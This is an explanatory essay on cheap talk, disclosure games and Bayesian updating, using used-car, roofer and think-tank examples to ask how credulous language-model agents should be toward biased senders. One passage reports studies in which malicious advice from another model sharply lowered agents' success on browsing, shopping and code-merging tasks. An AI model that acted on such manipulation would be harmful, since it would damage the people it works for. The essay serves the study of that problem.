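# How far an AI system should trust a sender with opposed interests: cheap talk, disclosure and the measured credulity of language models

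## The receiver's problem and what counts as credulity

Strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies what happens when one party (the sender) knows something and sends a message to another (the receiver), who then acts, and the two want different things. The classic models date from the early 1980s and differ in what the receiver can check. In cheap talk, messages are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled it in 1982 with a biased adviser, whose messages grow vaguer as its interests move away from the receiver's. In separate models from 1981 by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, the receiver can verify messages, so the sender may withhold facts but cannot successfully misstate them.

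Large language models now act as both senders and receivers. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, describe hospitals that use them to write insurance claims and insurers that use them to screen claims, and expect the same pattern in recruitment and commerce. An agent that shops or hires for somebody reads text whose authors profit from one particular decision, and its mistakes harm the person it works for. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, argue that such an agent has to weigh a sales pitch by the motives behind it, and that the usual training does little to teach this because it rewards following instructions and satisfying the user. Distrusting everything would not solve the problem, because an agent that gives no weight to any job application cannot tell the applicants apart.

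### One car, one claim

Suppose a buyer is looking at a used car. With probability 0.3 the car is good and worth 100 to the buyer; otherwise it is bad and worth 0. The price is 50. The seller knows whether the car is good and wants a sale either way.

If the buyer learns nothing from the seller, the car is worth 30 on average and buying it loses 20, so the buyer should decline and earn 0. That 0 is the no-message payoff, which is what the receiver would earn on average by ignoring the sender. Buying is worthwhile only if the probability of a good car exceeds 0.5.

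Now the seller announces that the car is good. The buyer's probability before reading the message is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in terms of odds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

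The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the message is if its claim is true than if it is false. Here the prior odds that the car is good are 3 to 7, and the buyer needs odds of at least 1 to 1, so the message has to be at least 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely from the owner of a good car as from the owner of a bad one. Suppose owners of good cars always make the claim, and a share q of owners of bad cars make it too. The likelihood ratio is then 1/q, which meets the buyer's threshold only if q is at most 3/7.

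| Share of bad-car owners who claim "good" (q) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Right action on hearing the claim | Average payoff, acting rightly | Average payoff, always believing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 1 | buy | 15 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.68 | buy | 8 | 8 |
| 0.43 | 2.33 | 0.5 | either | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.42 | decline | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | decline | 0 | −20 |

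In the bottom row of the table, the likelihood ratio is one, so the message carries no information and leaves the buyer's belief unchanged.

The formula has no term for how convincing the message sounds. If nine in ten sellers deliver the same polished pitch whatever car they own, its likelihood ratio is one. A clumsy note that 20% of good-car owners and 2% of bad-car owners write has a likelihood ratio of ten and raises the posterior to 0.81. Polish is evidence of a good car only to the extent that owners of bad cars find it harder to produce, and that can change quickly.

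In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large online labour market, gave some of its workers a tool for generating cover letters tailored to each job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed more than five million applications around the launch. Workers with access sent more closely tailored letters, but the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. Employers also gave less weight to letters written without the tool, since they couldn't tell which were which. They relied more on workers' records on the platform, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool came out, so the tool may not account for the whole fall. Still, a fall is what Bayes' rule implies when weak applicants can send letters that only strong ones used to write.

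### Where the buyer gets its q

So far we have assumed that the buyer knows q. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that a Bayesian reply requires knowing the sender's signalling rule, which links what the sender knows to what it sends, and that in cheap talk the receiver does not know this rule in advance. Bayesian persuasion, a related theory, removes this difficulty by having the sender commit to a rule before it learns the facts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) treats advice from language models as cheap talk, because the models usually write after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders could verify.

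One way to find q is for the buyer, or someone acting for it, to count how often similar claims have turned out false. The receiver's best response is its optimal action given how senders actually behave, and the table lists it in each row.

The other way is to reason from the seller's incentives to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does best given the other's, with beliefs that follow from those strategies. The row with q at 0.2 is not an equilibrium. If buyers buy whenever they hear the claim, four in five owners of bad cars are giving up a sale by being honest, and a seller who cares only about the sale would make the claim too. Once they all do, q is 1 and the buyer declines. If sellers care only about the sale and buyers can't check the claim, no car is sold in equilibrium. The claim then carries no information and the buyer ignores it, which economists call babbling.

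These two routes can lead to opposite responses to the same message, and experiments suggest that they often will. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, review studies in which human senders overcommunicate, revealing more than equilibrium predicts. A buyer who trusts such senders more than equilibrium allows may be judging them correctly.

### Why reading the message cannot hurt, and when it does

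A buyer with correct beliefs about the seller cannot lose on average by reading what the seller writes. The reason is that it can always throw the message away. Take each possible message in turn. The buyer picks whichever action has the highest expected payoff under its posterior, and the action it would have chosen with no message at all is still on the menu, so its choice is at least as good as that one. This holds message by message. Weight each message by how often it arrives, and the average comes out at or above the no-message payoff:

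Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here m runs over messages, a runs over actions, and u(a) is the payoff from a. I. J. Good published the general proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

By this result, the no-message payoff is a floor on the buyer's average payoff, provided that reading is free and does not itself alter the car or the price. A single purchase can still turn out worse. With q at 0.2, the buyer is right to buy on hearing the claim, yet 32% of the cars it buys are bad and it loses 50 on each, so one bad purchase is poor evidence of credulity.

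A mistaken belief about the sender can push the buyer's average payoff below this floor. If the buyer thinks q is 0.2 when it is really 0.9, it buys every time it hears the claim and loses 16.5 on average, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A buyer that ignored the claim would lose nothing.

Some mistakes of this sort do more harm than others. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares agents that overreact, moving further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows, with agents that underreact, stopping somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. In his example, the prior is 0.5, a safe action yields 0, and a risky one gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad, so the risk is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 0.6. A favourable signal should move the agent to 0.56. An overreacting agent moves to 0.63, takes the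 risk and loses about 1.9 on average each time the signal arrives. Whitmeyer notes that for any agent that overreacts, there is some decision in which the loss from information has no limit. An agent that underreacts never does worse on average than it would without information, a result he credits to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri. In the car example, a buyer that moves only halfway from 0.3 to the correct 0.68 stops at 0.49 and declines, so it misses an average gain of 8 but loses nothing.

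Underreaction is safe because it keeps the receiver close to its prior, but this does not justify distrust. A suspicious receiver can move far from its prior in the opposite direction. If the chance of a good car is raised to 0.7, a buyer who hears nothing should buy and earn 20. Suppose every seller praises the car, so that praise carries no information, but the buyer treats it as a sign of a bad car. The buyer declines and earns 0, which is 20 below the floor.

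The mistaken belief can also come from the sender. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who tell the receiver how to interpret evidence that both can see. In one example, the persuader chooses how many of the latest coin flips should count and picks a run that favours their case. A car seller does much the same by insisting that only the last year's repair bills matter. The paper splits the effect on the receiver into two parts. Replacing the receiver's own reading of the evidence with the true one cannot hurt the receiver on average. Replacing the true reading with the persuader's cannot help the receiver, as long as the persuader could have got the true one accepted.

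### Credulous compared with what?

Credulity is believing a message more than some benchmark warrants, and the benchmark has to be stated because there is more than one. A buyer who buys at q = 0.2 is credulous by the equilibrium standard but correct by the best-response standard. Economists have mostly used the equilibrium standard. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), a credulous receiver takes the message literally or applies some other fixed rule that isn't derived from the sender's equilibrium behavior. Senders in that model exaggerate. A rational receiver who knows about the conflict of interest corrects for the exaggeration and recovers the truth, while a credulous one ends up with too high an estimate.

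Skepticism is discounting a claim, or reading an omission as unfavourable, because of the sender's interests. It is often correct, and where sellers can prove their claims, it can force them to disclose the facts, a process known as unraveling. Skepticism becomes an error when it exceeds the benchmark. Lore and Heydari report that some human receivers underweight messages this way, out of risk aversion or general distrust.

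### Three ways to measure it

The most direct measure compares beliefs with a computed posterior. A language model's belief here is the number it gives when asked. If q is 0.6, the posterior is 0.42, so a model that puts the chance of a good car at 0.8 is 0.38 too high. The method needs a known q or a theory that supplies one. Wu and colleagues use a theory from cognitive science in which a speaker weighs the listener's reward against its own. They work out what a rational listener would infer from a recommendation and correlate the language models' answers with the result. A correlation tests whether the answers rise and fall with the benchmark, but it doesn't measure whether they are too high overall. A model whose every estimate was 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1, so detecting that kind of credulity requires the raw gap between the estimates and the benchmark.

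Credulity can also be measured from payoffs, without asking the model anything. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models on web browsing, online shopping and code-merging tasks, first alone and then with a second model advising them. Alone, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Malicious advice lowered that by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The unadvised score is the floor here, but a receiver need only meet it on average across all the senders it might face, so a loss to malicious advisers does not by itself prove a mistake. On these figures, following advice as the models did would still beat ignoring it if fewer than about one in three advisers were malicious and the rest were helpful.

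A follow-up by Robinson and colleagues gives better evidence of a mistake. They had the models put a value on the advised action before acting. On average, the models rated malicious advice below zero and helpful advice above it. They could tell the two apart fairly well, which suggests that part of the loss came from failing to act on their own judgments. If the researchers had measured only payoffs, the whole loss would have looked like the result of false belief.

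The third method has a judge read the transcript. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, set language models to haggle over groceries and had another model, GPT-5.2, rate the less informed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Buyers run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, who did not know the seller's lowest acceptable price, averaged 2.58, or mildly credulous. Yet they did very well, taking 70% of the gains from trade against sellers who knew both sides' limits. The rating and the payoff may disagree partly because the judge could see both sides' true limits. Trust that looks misplaced to a judge with that information may have been reasonable for a buyer who knew only a price range.

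## An adviser whose claims cannot be checked

A used-car seller who cares only about the sale cannot persuade a rational buyer by calling the car good, because owners of bad cars would say the same. Having more messages to choose from doesn't help. Suppose the buyer starts with a 0.3 probability that the car is good and buys only if that probability rises to at least 0.5. If several messages led to a sale, every seller would use one of them, even if owners of good cars favoured one and owners of bad cars another. The buyer's posteriors after these messages would then have to average 0.3, so at least one message would leave the buyer at 0.3 or lower, and the buyer would stop buying on hearing it.

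*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) traces the failure to what the sender wants the receiver to believe. In its example, a company must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, "my ability is high" gives the company no information, because she would say it even if her ability were low. Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

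The same failure occurs when the receiver has more than two possible actions. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), a government official wants a politician to choose a higher number, whatever the facts. If the politician's choice varied with the message, the official would send whichever message produced the highest choice, so babbling is the only equilibrium. But many advisers want a choice only somewhat higher than the one best for the receiver, and then their messages can still convey some information.

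### An adviser who exaggerates only so far

Take a homeowner who asks a roofer how much of a roof needs replacing. Call the true share ω, and suppose that before the roofer speaks, the homeowner thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The homeowner then chooses a share a to replace, and wants a to equal ω. The roofer earns more on a bigger job but has no wish to strip a sound roof, and wants a to equal ω + b. The number b is the bias, and both sides know it. Each side loses the square of the distance from its own ideal:

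homeowner's loss = (a − ω)²

roofer's loss = (a − ω − b)²

This is the simplest version of the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*.

Exact honesty cannot last here, because if the homeowner takes the roofer's figure at face value, the roofer adds b to it, and if the homeowner subtracts b, the roofer adds 2b. As Farrell and Rabin point out, this makes the roofer's word worthless only if a message must have a precise meaning. Suppose the homeowner will only ever hear "a little" or "a lot". A roofer looking at a fairly sound roof would like to exaggerate slightly, but could do so only by saying "a lot", which may be a bigger exaggeration than the roofer wants.

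To find out how fine the vocabulary can be, suppose the homeowner responds to the roofer's messages with N different actions, a₁ < a₂ < … < a_N. The roofer sends whichever message produces the action nearest to ω + b, so the values of ω that lead to each action form an interval, or cell. The cells have boundaries t₀ = 0 < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. A homeowner who learns only which cell ω is in does best to choose the cell's midpoint.

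At a cut point, the roofer must be indifferent between the two neighbouring actions, since otherwise roofers just to one side of it would switch messages. The roofer's ideal there lies halfway between the two actions:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁) / 2

Putting in the midpoints for the actions gives

tⱼ + b = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁) / 4

and rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

So each cell is longer than the one below it by 4b. The N lengths have to add up to 1, which fixes the length of the first:

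ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This length has to be positive, which requires N(N − 1) < 1/(2b). The largest number of cells that satisfies the condition is

N_max = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two cells require b to be below 1/4. At b = 1/4 the first of them shrinks to nothing, and the single cell that remains is babbling. A roofer who wants to replace a quarter of the roof more than necessary is as little use to the homeowner as the car seller is to the buyer.

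Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this partition form under much more general priors and payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum to the 1982 paper, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

### A bias of 0.12, and smaller ones

With b = 0.12, the formula allows two cells. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The homeowner replaces 13% of the roof on hearing "a little" and 63% on hearing "a lot". A roofer who finds that exactly 26% needs replacing wants 38%, which is 25 percentage points from either action, so the cut point is correct. If 20% needs replacing, the roofer wants 32%. That is 19 points above what "a little" produces and 31 below what "a lot" does, so the roofer admits the damage is small.

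Within a cell of length ℓ, the homeowner's average squared error is ℓ²/12, and the roof falls in that cell with probability ℓ. The average loss is therefore

(0.26³ + 0.74³) / 12 ≈ 0.035

A homeowner who ignored the roofer would replace half of every roof and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Listening to the biased roofer's two vague words cuts that loss by more than half.

| Bias b | Most cells possible | Cell lengths, lowest first | Receiver's average loss |
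|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263, each 0.04 longer than the one before | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

Even a bias of one percentage point limits the roofer to seven distinct messages, and the top one covers more than a quarter of all roofs. The lowest messages cover narrower ranges because a low figure goes against the roofer's interest. When an adviser with an upward bias says that little needs doing, the homeowner can take that fairly precisely, but "a lot" is much vaguer.

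Exaggeration doesn't bring the roofer any extra work on average. The homeowner's actions average 0.26 × 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.5, which is exactly the average amount of work the roofs need. The roofer's loss is about 0.050, and it would be only 0.014 if the roofer could commit to reporting ω exactly. The vagueness leaves the homeowner worse off too, and neither side can end it alone.

A homeowner who believes every figure literally would do better than in this equilibrium, which makes the equilibrium an awkward standard of good judgement. The roofer would state ω + b, or 1 if ω + b exceeds 1, and the homeowner would lose at most b² = 0.0144, less than half the loss in equilibrium. Literal belief isn't itself an equilibrium, because a homeowner who knew the bias would start subtracting it and the roofer would start adding more. Still, believing more than equilibrium warrants can benefit the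 homeowner in this game, provided that the roofer's bias really is limited.

### Why the finest partition is an upper limit

A roofer and a homeowner may communicate less well than the table allows, because babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, even at zero. If the homeowner ignores whatever the roofer says, the roofer may as well talk at random, and if the roofer talks at random, the homeowner is right not to listen. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) explain that the model has exactly one equilibrium partition for each number of cells, from babbling, which has one cell, up to the finest partition. At b = 0.01 that makes seven equilibria. *Truthful AI Advisors*, in which language models play the roofer's part, therefore treats the finest partition as an upper limit. A sender who uses fewer cells may be playing a coarser equilibrium, but one who uses more reveals more than any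 equilibrium permits.

Economists usually assume the finest partition anyway, often because both sides do better on average with more cells. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, find this reason weak because the roofer speaks after seeing the roof, and by then some roofers would prefer the babbling equilibrium, in which the homeowner ignores the message. With b = 0.12, a roofer who finds that 38% of the roof needs replacing wants the homeowner to replace exactly 50%. The homeowner chooses 50% in the babbling equilibrium but 63% in the two-cell equilibrium.

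Farrell and Rabin argue against babbling on the grounds that people share a language, so listeners start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When Sally and the company want the same thing, babbling survives only if the company treats a plain statement of her ability as noise, which Farrell and Rabin call absurd. But they also give a counterexample to the idea that people will communicate as much as incentives allow. In this example, Sally knows which of two jobs is worth doing. The company can hire her for one of them, which gives her a payoff of 2 if it is the right job and 1 if it is the wrong one, or hire her as a manager who chooses the job herself, which gives her 3. In the more informative equilibrium, she reveals the right job in advance and gets 2. She would do better to say "I won't tell you before you hire me", so this equilibrium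 holds only if the company misunderstands those words as the name of a job.

Chen and colleagues propose a test that needs no theory of language. It rejects an equilibrium if the sender with the lowest news would rather have the receiver know the truth than accept the equilibrium outcome. A roofer with b = 0.12 who finds a perfect roof would like to replace 12% of it. Under babbling, the homeowner replaces 50%, which is 38 points more than the roofer wants. A homeowner who knew the truth would replace nothing, which is only 12 points less than the roofer wants, so babbling fails the test. In the two-cell equilibrium the homeowner replaces 13%, within one point of what the roofer wants, so that equilibrium passes. Chen and colleagues prove that only the finest partition passes in the roofer's game.

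They also explain why the test is reasonable to impose. Suppose lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff, or there is a small chance that the sender is honest regardless of incentives and the receiver takes the message at face value. As that loss or chance shrinks to zero, the equilibria that remain all pass the test. The proofs cover only equilibria in which senders with higher news send higher messages, so they too assume some order in the language.

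*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) makes that order a rule, so a higher message may never mean a lower state. Each side repeatedly adjusts to what the other did last. In the roofer's game with b = 0.12 and two messages, suppose roofers start honestly, saying "a lot" only for roofs above a cut point of 0.5. Homeowners respond with 0.75 to "a lot" and 0.25 to the other message. Roofers then say "a lot" for anything above 0.38, homeowners lower their responses to 0.69 and 0.19, and the cut point falls to 0.32, then 0.29, approaching 0.26. With a bias of 0.3, the same process lowers the cut point to zero, and roofers end up saying "a lot" about every roof.

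Gordon and colleagues prove that adjustment of this kind leads to the finest partition from any starting point in the roofer's game, as long as there are enough messages. If there are more than enough, another of their procedures, which repeatedly discards inferior strategies, leaves only the highest messages in use. If the finest partition had three cells, an adviser with a hundred-point scale would give only marks at the top of the scale, and a receiver who took them literally would greatly overrate everything.

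So the finest partition is a reasonable guess when the two parties share a language and have had time to adapt to each other. For a first message from a stranger, it is only an upper limit on what a fully strategic sender would reveal, and human senders in experiments often reveal more.

### Which of two cars is better

Suppose the car seller has two cars on the lot. Each is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the seller earns the same on either. The buyer wants only one, at the same price of 50. The seller says "the one on the left is better". When both cars are good or both are bad, the seller tosses a coin to decide which to name.

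The buyer can believe this comparison and buy the car the seller names, even though praise alone could not have sold either car. If the left-hand car is good, the seller names it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85. If it is bad, the seller names it only when the other car is also bad and the coin favours it, so the probability is 0.7 × ½ = 0.35. The likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.35, or about 2.43, just above the 2.33 that the buyer requires. The named car is good whenever at least one of the two is, so it is good with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and buying it gains the buyer 1 on average.

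The seller has no reason to lie, because naming either car produces a sale. If the seller names the left-hand car, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the other is good falls from 0.3 to 0.09. With three cars, the best one has a 0.66 chance of being good, and the buyer's average gain rises to almost 16.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, work through a similar case with two products. The quality of each product and the value to the buyer of walking away are all equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Without advice, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time. The buyer's average outcome also rises, from 0.63 to 0.72. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that when a seller has several products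 that look alike in advance, the seller can do no better with cheap talk than to name the best one.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth can always say something credible when there are at least two things to talk about, even if it cares far more about one of them. Suppose a seller has two products, and a point in a square represents their qualities, with one product on each axis. A line divides the square, and the seller says only which side the point is on. Each answer gives the buyer a different pair of estimates, and the seller will usually prefer one pair. As the line turns gradually through half a circle, the two answers swap places, so the seller's preference between them reverses. At some angle in between, the seller must be indifferent and so has nothing to gain by lying. The argument fails for a single quality because there is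 no line to turn, and the seller always prefers a higher estimate.

A comparison can also be credible when the sender has a favourite, but the receiver has to discount it. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if the chance that it is the good one is at least 3/4. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. In equilibrium it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and also a third of the time when it is not. After that recommendation, the chance that the second reform is good is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The lawmaker is then indifferent between passing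 it and doing nothing, and so gains only when the think tank recommends the first reform. The lawmaker passes the second reform half the time it is recommended. The think tank therefore expects ½ × 2 = 1 from recommending the second reform and gets 1 from recommending the first, so it has no reason to deviate.

The receiver's own leanings can distort comparisons too. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che and colleagues, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about which option is best but is more eager than the decision maker to see some option chosen rather than none. When some options look better in advance, the adviser sometimes recommends one the decision maker will accept more readily, even though another is better.

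A comparison that helps a single listener, who never does worse on average than with no message, may harm a group that decides together. In a trial that Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe, some jurors care about whether the defendant is guilty and others about whether the defendant deserves punishment. The defence lawyer can credibly say which of the two points is weaker for the prosecution, and needs to win over only one kind of juror because conviction requires a unanimous vote. In their simplest case, this lowers the chance of conviction from 1/4 to 2/9 and leaves both kinds of juror worse off on average.

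### How fragile comparative claims are

The comparison between the two cars works because the seller is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose instead that each seller earns slightly more on one of the cars, and the buyer cannot tell which. Every seller then names the car with the higher commission. The buyer can respond more favorably to one recommendation than the other, but this changes only which commissions lead the seller to name each car. The cars' quality still doesn't affect the recommendation, so the buyer is back at 0.3. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports a general result of this kind, proved by Diehl and Kuzmics in 2021, that none of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's informative equilibria survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences.

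Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result holds up better under the narrower kinds of uncertainty they had considered. Some communication survives if the sender's preferences can be of only a few types, fewer than the number of products, or if there is only a small chance that the sender differs from the expected type. How small that chance must be depends on the case. If some sellers are indifferent and the rest follow their commission, the buyer in the two-car example should buy only if at least 95% of sellers are indifferent, while with three cars 56% is enough.

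A buyer has more reason to trust a comparison from a seller who cares even slightly about the facts. If a bad recommendation brings complaints that cost the seller more than the difference in commission, the seller strictly prefers to name the better car. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) explains more generally that no behaviour by the receiver can make a sender who is indifferent to the facts strictly prefer to be informative, but a slight concern for the facts makes this possible. Reviews, returns and repeat business may therefore give a seller a reason to compare two cars honestly, even when they are far too weak to make the seller admit that both are bad.

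Receivers may also have private information. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, show that even a little of it breaks some equilibria. With two possible states, the sender's best informative equilibrium survives only if some message reveals one of the states for certain. The think tank meets this condition because it recommends the first reform only when that reform is the good one.

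### What the receiver has to know

A receiver who applies this benchmark first considers what the sender wants. If the sender wants the same action whatever the facts, the receiver ignores the sender's praise of a single option and acts on its own prior beliefs. If the sender wants only somewhat more than the receiver does, the receiver works out which states would have led the sender to send this message and acts on their average. If the sender gains equally from either of two options, the receiver can believe the sender about which is better but must still judge whether that option is good enough.

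Each step requires knowledge that the message doesn't supply. A homeowner who expects a bias of 0.12 responds with 0.13 or 0.63. If the roofer's bias is really 0.4, the roofer says "a lot" about every roof, and the homeowner loses 0.100 on average, more than the 0.083 from ignoring the advice. The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. An adviser who wants 0.12 less than the homeowner needs, perhaps an insurer's surveyor, has cells of width 0.74 and 0.26, and the right responses are 0.37 and 0.87. A homeowner who mistook the surveyor for a roofer and responded with 0.13 and 0.63 would lose 0.093 on average. The prior alone can determine whether to follow a recommendation. If each of the two cars were good with probability 0.28 instead of 0.3, the better one would be good with probability 0.48, and the buyer should turn down even an honest recommendation.

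Making advisers disclose their interests, an obvious remedy, can reduce communication. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite two results that show this for an adviser with a single quantity to report. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis (2005) showed that revealing the adviser's bias can reduce communication when the receiver is unsure of its size. Li and Madarasz (2008) showed that revealing it always does so when the receiver is unsure of its direction.

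## A seller who can prove its claims or stay silent

Praise alone could not sell a used car, because owners of bad cars would offer the same praise. A verifiable message, such as a good inspection report that the buyer can confirm is genuine, can sell the car because the owner of a bad car has no good report to show.

Suppose the report grades the car from 1 to 5, and the car is worth its grade in thousands of dollars. Before hearing from the seller, buyers think each grade is equally likely. Several buyers compete, so the car sells for whatever they expect it to be worth. The buyers know the seller has the report, and the seller either shows it or says nothing.

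If no seller showed the report, every car would sell for the average, 3. Owners of cars graded 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller's car is a 3 at best, and its price falls to 2. Now the owner of a 3 has a reason to show the report too.

| Grades whose owners stay silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Owners who would now gain by showing |
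|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The owner of a car graded 1 gets 1 whether or not they disclose the grade, so the unraveling stops there. Buyers correctly treat silence as the worst grade, so they end up knowing every grade, although nobody forced the sellers to reveal anything.

### The worst that a message leaves open

Milgrom (1981) proved this for a richer game in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He may conceal any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but whatever he says must be true. With a car graded 4, for instance, he could say "at least 3". The buyer should take that to mean 3, because a seller with a better car would have claimed more. In equilibrium, Milgrom's buyer always assumes the least favourable facts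 consistent with the message.

The proof doesn't work down the grades one at a time. Since a seller can always prove the exact truth, no seller will send a message that leaves buyers with an estimate below the car's real worth. So for every car,

buyers' estimate after the message ≥ the car's true worth

Buyers who understand how sellers behave are right on average across all cars, so if their estimate were too high for one car, it would have to be too low for another. The inequality rules that out, so the estimate is exact for every car. Grossman reached the same result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, by what Milgrom describes as essentially the same argument.

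Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium that resembles babbling. He sets it aside because it requires the buyer to disregard even precise proof about the product. That objection doesn't apply to cheap talk, where messages contain no proof for the receiver to disregard.

The result depends on several conditions. Proof must cost the seller nothing. Buyers must know that the seller has the facts and which way it wants to sway their beliefs, and they must infer the worst from its silence. The price must also rise when buyers think even slightly better of the product. If one of these conditions fails, buyers may no longer be right to assume the worst when the seller stays silent.

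### A seller who may have nothing to show

Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers can seldom do. A private seller who shows no inspection report may be hiding a bad one, or may never have ordered one. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, traces the study of this problem to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, in which a sender with evidence can pretend to have none.

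To see what silence is worth here, let the car's quality ω be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability q the seller has no evidence, whatever the car is like. Otherwise the seller has proof of ω and can show it or not. Let x be the buyer's estimate of a silent seller's car. A seller with proof stays silent if ω is below x, so silence comes from two groups. Sellers without evidence make up a share q of all sellers, and their cars average ½. Sellers hiding bad news make up a share (1 − q)x, and their cars average x/2. The buyer's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

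x = (q · ½ + (1 − q)x · x/2) / (q + (1 − q)x)

Multiplying out gives (1 − q)x² + 2qx − q = 0, and the positive solution is

x = √q / (1 + √q)

When q is 0.25, a buyer should value a silent seller's car at 1/3. A quarter of all sellers have no evidence, and another quarter (a third of the remaining three quarters) have evidence but hide it. The first group's cars average 1/2 and the second group's average 1/6. Because the groups are the same size, they average 1/3 together, which is well above the worst case of 0 but below the prior mean of 1/2.

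| Chance that the seller has no evidence (q) | What silence is worth | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.44 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.50 | none |

The share of sellers who stay silent is the square root of the share who lack evidence, so even a small chance that a seller lacks evidence leads to much more silence. If only one seller in a hundred lacks evidence, one in ten stays silent.

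A buyer who still assumes the worst about silence can make large errors. Suppose the buyer only wants an accurate estimate and loses the square of the error, as the homeowner did with the roofer. Take q = 0.25 and let sellers know how the buyer reads silence. A buyer who reads it correctly, as 1/3, loses 0.037 on average. One who ignores the seller's motives and reads it as 1/2 loses 0.052. One who reads it as 0 loses 0.083, which is no better than never looking at any evidence. Reading silence as 0 makes every seller with proof show it, so the only silent sellers are those without proof, and the buyer treats their ordinary cars as worthless.

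In this example, 1/3 is also the reading the buyer would choose if it could commit to one in advance. Jiang cites a more general result by Hart and colleagues from 2017. In equilibria where senders tell the whole truth whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, and receivers take unexpected disclosures at face value, the receiver does as well as if it had committed to a response in advance.

### Selected facts

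Sellers often show some of their evidence and withhold the rest. Milgrom studies a buyer who can take in only k facts out of a known total of N. In equilibrium, the seller shows the k best facts, and the buyer concludes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst one shown.

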